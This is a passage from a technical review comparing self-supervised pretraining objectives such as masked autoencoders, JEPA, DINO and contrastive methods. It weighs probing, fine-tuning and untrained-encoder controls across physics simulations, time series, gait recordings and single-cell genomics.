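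The gap between masking and latent prediction depends heavily on the probe. On MVP, V-JEPA led VideoMAE by 12 points with a linear probe but by only 3 with an attentive one. The masked encoder evidently had most of the information, but in a form that was harder for a linear probe to extract. With encoders of the same size and attentive probes, the two families differed significantly on MVP but not on IntPhys 2, whose test set has only 51 scenes. VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 there amounts to about four scenes. The training videos also differed, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of the training objective.

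A high score doesn't always come from tracking events over time either. When Punzo's group shuffled the frames of each clip, V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2 didn't change with either the linear or the attentive probe. On MVP, shuffling lowered every score. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a 2025 opinion paper, is more pessimistic about both families of encoder. It reports that three V-JEPA models and a VideoMAE model, trained on different collections of video, were all near chance at telling possible from impossible events.

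### When fine-tuning changes the result

Fine-tuning is an even stronger readout than an attentive probe because it changes the encoder itself. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can hide what a network learned and can also make it appear to have knowledge it never had.

Internò and colleagues use the orbit-predicting transformer of Vafa and colleagues, which gave the wrong law of gravity after fine-tuning, as their example of hidden knowledge. They repeated that experiment and compared the fully fine-tuned network with a linear probe on the frozen network, using 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of each planet's speed and distance. Internò and colleagues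 blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

The score of 0.91 from Internò's group weakens Vafa's negative result but doesn't overturn it. A network that only continues an ellipse has to track the planet's distance from the sun, and the force depends on that distance. Liu and colleagues recovered about 90 per cent of the variation in force from a network that seemed to work this way. The force can therefore be decodable even if the network doesn't rely on it, and Vafa's test measured reliance. The 0.91 may also be somewhat too high, because Internò's group chose which layer to probe using the same 50 test sets.

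Results on simulations of exploding stars could lead to the opposite mistake. None of the next-step models had learned to forecast these simulations well, and a linear probe for the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140 per cent. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18 per cent. That improvement came from training on the labels, so the 18 per cent figure alone would give pretraining too much credit.

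Internò's group recommends linear probes on frozen networks, but these need careful baselines too. In one of the group's tests, on turbulent gas, the probes predicted the total internal energy, which is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole field. Pressure was one of the network's inputs. The probe on the frozen network applied the same few weights at every point, summed the results, and had an average error of 37 per cent. The baseline on the raw input had an error of 59 per cent, but it used a separate weight for every value in the field, which makes overfitting easy. A probe that applied the same weight to the raw pressure at every point would need only that one weight, 1.5, and should be almost exact. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pretraining made the energy easier to extract.

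### Controls for ranking encoders

Researchers should apply the same form of probe to the raw input, the trained encoder's representations, and the representations of an untrained encoder of the same design. To credit an encoder with learning physics, they also need a control trained without the physics, such as Modgil's non-physical JEPA. For films, they should test shuffled frames and remove whatever can be predicted from the age of the flow.

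Researchers should use validation data to choose which layer to probe, and should consider the same number of candidate layers for every encoder. They should report results for several strengths of probe, because if a stronger probe closes the gap between two encoders, both contain the information but one makes it harder to read. They should also check stronger probes with scrambled labels. Punzo's attentive probes passed this check, with scores falling to around chance or below.

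Researchers should choose the target quantities as carefully as the probe. If none of the targets depends on position, an encoder trained to ignore position will look the most general. A fair list would include quantities that each training objective is likely to leave poorly represented, such as the position of an eddy for invariance training and coefficients that only slightly affect the data for reconstruction. Researchers should set the list and the passing scores before they see any results.

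They should also repeat the winning comparison with new training runs. To pass in Modgil's second study, the VICReg penalties had to lower prominence by at least 0.20 for both velocity and vorticity. On the same sealed data, the models from the exploratory stage would have passed, but the newly trained models failed because prominence dropped by only 0.149 for vorticity.

A masked autoencoder would be an inexpensive addition to such a study. Modgil's entire programme took about 70 hours on one consumer graphics card.

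## Comparisons in time series and other sciences

Major and colleagues ran a kind of experiment on time series that physics lacks, changing only the pretraining objective and then testing the encoder on several kinds of task. They pretrained the same eight-layer transformer with each of seven objectives on about 680,000 windows from the Monash collection, which covers finance, weather, energy and other fields. They tested every encoder on forecasting, classification and anomaly detection, usually with five random starting points. Their controls were a frozen encoder with random weights and the same network trained from scratch on the labels.

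The masked autoencoder filled in a hidden 40 per cent of each window, and the next-patch model predicted the last 6 patches from the first 21. A diffusion model restored noisy patches, given the clean patches before them. The other four objectives, DINO, SoftCLT, JEPA and LeJEPA, compared representations. DINO did so by invariance and SoftCLT by contrast. The table shows how often each objective beat its control, and the objective's average accuracy over the nine classification datasets.

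| Objective | Forecasting, frozen (of 7) | Anomalies, frozen (of 15) | Classification, frozen (of 9) | Classification, fine-tuned (of 9) | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | – | – | – | – | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Masked | 1 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 52.8% | 64.2% |
| Next patch | 2 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 57.4% | 63.7% |
| Diffusion | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 55.3% | 61.6% |
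| DINO | 2 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 51.8% | 64.1% |
| SoftCLT | 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| JEPA | 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 52.3% | 56.7% |
| LeJEPA | 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 60.9% | 63.4% |

No objective was best overall. Pretraining helped most with detecting anomalies, a task in which a small head reconstructs the signal from the frozen encoder's output and the researchers flag moments with large errors. It helped least with forecasting, where the pretrained encoders had a lower squared error than a randomly initialised one in only 9 of 49 comparisons. After fine-tuning, they beat training from scratch in 3 of 35 comparisons, by at most 0.002.

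Even pretraining on forecasting didn't improve forecasting. On hourly readings from power equipment, the fine-tuned next-patch model had an error of 0.470, against 0.415 for a network trained from scratch. But in the physics comparison by Zhou, Barati Farimani and two colleagues, pretraining on forecasting most often gave the best forecasts.

The difference may lie partly in the data. Most of the physics tests used equations from the pretraining set, but only two of the seven forecasting datasets, on electricity and road traffic, also appear in the Monash collection. Overlap can't fully explain the difference, because no frozen encoder pretrained on Monash beat random weights on those two. But when Major's group pretrained only on the target dataset, errors fell in 34 of 49 comparisons. The frozen next-patch encoder then beat the random one on four of the seven datasets, and the masked encoder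 on three. Physics has an advantage because a new fluid at least shares advection and diffusion with the old ones, while road traffic and heart sounds may share very little.

### A good starting point but a poor frozen encoder

The masked autoencoder's results depended on how it was used. With a frozen encoder and a linear probe, it classified slightly worse on average than an encoder with random weights. With a small non-linear probe, it beat random weights on five of nine datasets. After fine-tuning, it was the only objective to beat training from scratch on all nine, although three of those margins were within the variation between runs.

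This is some of the best evidence for masking as a general method, but it is evidence that masking provides good starting weights for further training. It gives little support to the claim that masking produces a general *representation*, because the encoder needs retraining before it is useful.

Part of the weakness may come from the implementation. The decoder was a single linear layer. In experiments on photographs, Kaiming He and colleagues had found that a decoder this shallow makes the encoder perform worse when it is frozen but hardly affects it when it is fine-tuned. The masking ratio was also low for a smooth signal. With 40 per cent of patches hidden, more than four in five hidden patches inside the window have a visible neighbour on at least one side. The group tuned learning rates and batch sizes for each objective but reports no search over masking ratios.

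Masking compares less well with other objectives on its worst dataset than on average. After fine-tuning, it trailed the best objective by as much as 15.3 points on a classification dataset. The largest gap was 13.4 points for next-patch prediction, 14.0 for LeJEPA and 14.8 for DINO. Next-patch prediction was slightly more general by this measure, but the differences are too small to rank the four objectives.

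LeJEPA, by contrast, had the highest accuracy on five of nine classification datasets with a linear probe, but on only two after fine-tuning. It led on the same five when Major and colleagues repeated the linear-probe comparison with identical learning rates and batch sizes. On arm gestures, its linear-probe accuracy was 71.7 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent for the masked encoder and 36.6 per cent for random weights.

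In forecasting, LeJEPA had a larger error than random weights on every dataset, and almost twice the error on road traffic. The group suspects that LeJEPA's penalty against collapse destroys the continuity that forecasting requires. DINO's results support this. Like LeJEPA, DINO learns from altered copies, but it has no such penalty and forecast much better.

Pretraining gains don't always mean that a network has learned about the real world, either. The group pretrained on artificial curves made by combining random trends and cycles, using the same number of windows as before. For frozen classification, these curves did better than the real Monash data in 37 of 63 comparisons. Similarly, made-up dynamics had prepared Modgil's encoders for fluid quantities better than real flow did.

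### How much random weights can do

An untrained encoder is a strong baseline for time series in general. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) compared seven released models with randomly initialized versions, using five for each model. They froze all the encoders, trained four kinds of classifier on their outputs and measured accuracy on up to 27 datasets per model.

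| Model | Pretraining | Pretrained | Random weights | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | Masked | 70.3% | 68.0% | 2.29 |
| MOMENT-Base | Masked | 69.8% | 68.4% | 1.43 |
| MOMENT-Large | Masked | 70.2% | 68.4% | 1.76 |
| Mantis | Contrastive | 72.8% | 70.2% | 2.56 |
| MantisV2 | Contrastive | 72.1% | 69.5% | 2.58 |
| UniTS | Several tasks | 65.1% | 62.8% | 2.24 |
| NuTime | Invariance | 62.6% | 57.4% | 5.19 |

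The average gain from pretraining was 2.58 points. Only NuTime's gain remained statistically significant after correction for testing seven models, and NuTime also had the weakest random baseline and the lowest final accuracy. A model can therefore gain a lot from pretraining and still be a poor encoder. The three masked models and UniTS gained the least, with UniTS ranking between two of the masked models. A larger masked model didn't gain more than a small one.

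A score can be very misleading without an untrained control. MOMENT scores 70 per cent with masked pretraining, but the same network scores 68 with random weights. The objectives can't be ranked from these rows, because each family has its own architecture and training data.

ROCKET, an older method that applies random filters to a series and trains only a simple classifier, did better than all seven. On the 24 datasets that every method completed, it averaged 75.4 per cent, while the best pretrained model, Mantis, averaged 73.1. However, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested only frozen encoders, and the masked autoencoder from Major's group did well when it was fine-tuned. Masked pretraining might therefore help more than these small gains suggest.

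### Which assumptions suit the way patients walk

The question of built-in assumptions is prominent with clinical recordings because hospitals have few patients and want to predict many things about each. Dey and Paez-Granados (2026), in *On the Role of Inductive Bias in Time-Series Pretraining*, asked which biases an objective should impose on recordings of people walking after a spinal cord injury. They cut recordings from 230 patients into windows of 100 time steps.

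Their model, PathoFM, trains on three tasks at once:

- Fill in hidden stretches that cover 80 per cent of a window.
- Predict the second half of a window from the first.
- Reconstruct a completely hidden window from other windows of the same patient.

All three tasks measure squared error on hidden raw values, so all are forms of masking in the broad sense. The researchers froze the encoder and tested it on patients who were not in its training data. One test was to distinguish paralysis of the legs from paralysis of all four limbs. They scored it by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Another test was to estimate the three components of the force between foot and ground, which they scored by correlation.

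| Pretraining | Type of paralysis | Force, x | Force, y | Force, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DINO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Identify the patient | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Diffusion | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| PathoFM, all three tasks | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Without hidden stretches | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Without predicting the second half | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
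| Without the patient's other windows | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Dey and Paez-Granados conclude that similarity-based objectives favour classification and lose the magnitudes needed to estimate forces, and that mixtures centred on dynamics transfer in the most balanced way. The contrastive results fit the first conclusion well, but DINO, which is also similarity-based, estimated the z force as well as any method in the table. Diffusion, which reconstructs raw values and should therefore estimate forces well, was the worst on two of the three force components.

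The emphasis on dynamics is harder to accept, because removing the forward prediction task changed no score in the table by more than 0.01, whereas removing the patient's other windows lowered every score. An assumption about medicine, that a patient's walk stays recognisable from one recording to the next, helped most. A similar approach in physics could train a network to reconstruct a hidden film from other films with the same coefficients, which would reward it for representing those coefficients.

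The test group contained only ten patients, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could come from one person. The study also has no encoder trained with ordinary masking alone, so it can't show whether that would have been enough.

### Hiding genes in single cells

If masking's advantage is that it needs little prior knowledge, that advantage should appear in single-cell genomics. Datasets in this field list how active each gene is in each of many cells. The genes in such a list have no spatial order, so cropping and rotating make no sense, and there is no governing equation from which to derive symmetries.

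*Delineating the effective use of self-supervised learning in single-cell genomics*, by Richter, Bahrami and colleagues, compared masking with similarity-based methods. Its pretrained models include one that hides random genes, one that hides whole programmes of genes, and one that uses Barlow Twins, a similarity-based method. According to Technology Networks' *Self-Supervised AI Used To Analyze Millions of Cells*, the comparison showed that masking is better suited to large single-cell datasets. In *Reusability report*, Yuan later tried the pretrained models on data that also record where each cell sits in the tissue.

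A benchmark from the same year gave the opposite result on some tasks. In *scSSL-Bench*, Ovcharenko and colleagues (2025) found that VICReg and the contrastive method from Ting Chen's group did best at identifying cell types and at combining different kinds of measurement from the same cells. Dataset size and the choice of training pairs could both explain the disagreement. The choice of pairs deserves attention because Ovcharenko and colleagues tried several ways of altering a cell to make a pair, and random masking worked best on every task, ahead of alterations designed specifically for cells.

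In that role, masking hides different genes in two copies of a cell's data, and the network learns to give both copies similar representations without reconstructing the hidden values. The result supports the idea that a crude change with few assumptions can beat an expert's design. But it is evidence for hiding values alone, while the claim about physics concerns hiding and reconstruction together. An experiment on PDEs could separate the two by training one encoder to fill in hidden patches and another to give similar representations to two differently masked copies of the same film.

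Researchers had reasons to expect a different outcome. *scMAE*, which proposes a masked autoencoder for sorting cells into groups, argues that randomly zeroing genes may miss important patterns between them. It adds that contrastive training may treat two cells of the same type as negatives and push them apart. VICReg avoids the second problem because it uses no negatives.

*Beyond Gene Reconstruction* (2026) argues that filling in individual gene values is poorly suited to describing a whole cell, and reports that adding a carefully limited contrastive objective gives representations that transfer better than those from reconstruction alone. The pairs must be biologically valid, the contrastive training must come at the right time, and the network must not be able to tell cells apart merely by which genes appear in the input, a shortcut similar to matching two crops of a photograph by their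 colour.

Similarity-based methods also differ from one another in what they discard. Cells processed in different laboratories differ for technical reasons, and a good representation should ignore those differences but keep the biological ones. On a large atlas of immune cells, *scSSL-Bench* gives the method of Chen's group 0.555 for keeping biology and 0.753 for removing technical differences. MoCo, another contrastive method, scores 0.404 and 0.882. The overall scores, 0.635 and 0.595, weight biology at 60 per cent. With a weight below about 46 per cent, MoCo would have the higher overall score, so even the ranking of two contrastive methods depends on how much a user cares about each kind of error.

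### Task, noise and augmentations as predictors

Whether a task's output is a category or a continuous value predicts some of these results. LeJEPA was the best frozen classifier of time series and the worst forecaster, and contrastive training was good at identifying the type of paralysis and poor at estimating forces. This pattern holds more for particular methods than for whole families, though. DINO had the lowest error of all the frozen encoders on one of the seven forecasting datasets, and masking was mediocre at both forecasting and classification until the researchers fine-tuned the encoder. It is therefore risky to assume that a masked encoder will be good at forecasting in physics simply because masked pretraining and forecasting both involve raw values.

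The amount of noise in the data does not reliably predict which method will do better. In the theory of Van Assel and colleagues, comparing representations works better when irrelevant features vary more than relevant ones. Magnetic recordings of the brain seem to meet this condition. In a test of detecting from these recordings whether a person was looking at a face, the fine-tuned masked autoencoder scored 50.5 per cent, close to guessing, and DINO scored 65.7. But on one set of electrical brain recordings, which are also noisy, the masked autoencoder came first with 87.2 per cent, and LeJEPA scored 78.2.

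A possible reason is that the electrical task depends on slow shifts in voltage, which are large enough for reconstruction to capture. If so, the useful signal's share of the variation matters more than the total amount of noise, as with the heated ring.

Good augmentations may matter most. Major and colleagues trained LeJEPA with four different sets of augmentations, and accuracy on recordings of spoken Japanese vowels ranged from 67.0 to 87.6 per cent, in single runs. The set that imitated moving frames and relativity gave 73.8 per cent on the vowels and the highest forecasting error of the four on the hourly power readings.

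Those transformations are symmetries of motion, but there is no reason to expect them in a speech recording or a power load. Masking avoids the mistake of assuming them, so it is a sensible choice for recordings whose symmetries are unknown. In a simulation, the researcher has the equation and can use it to check which symmetries hold.
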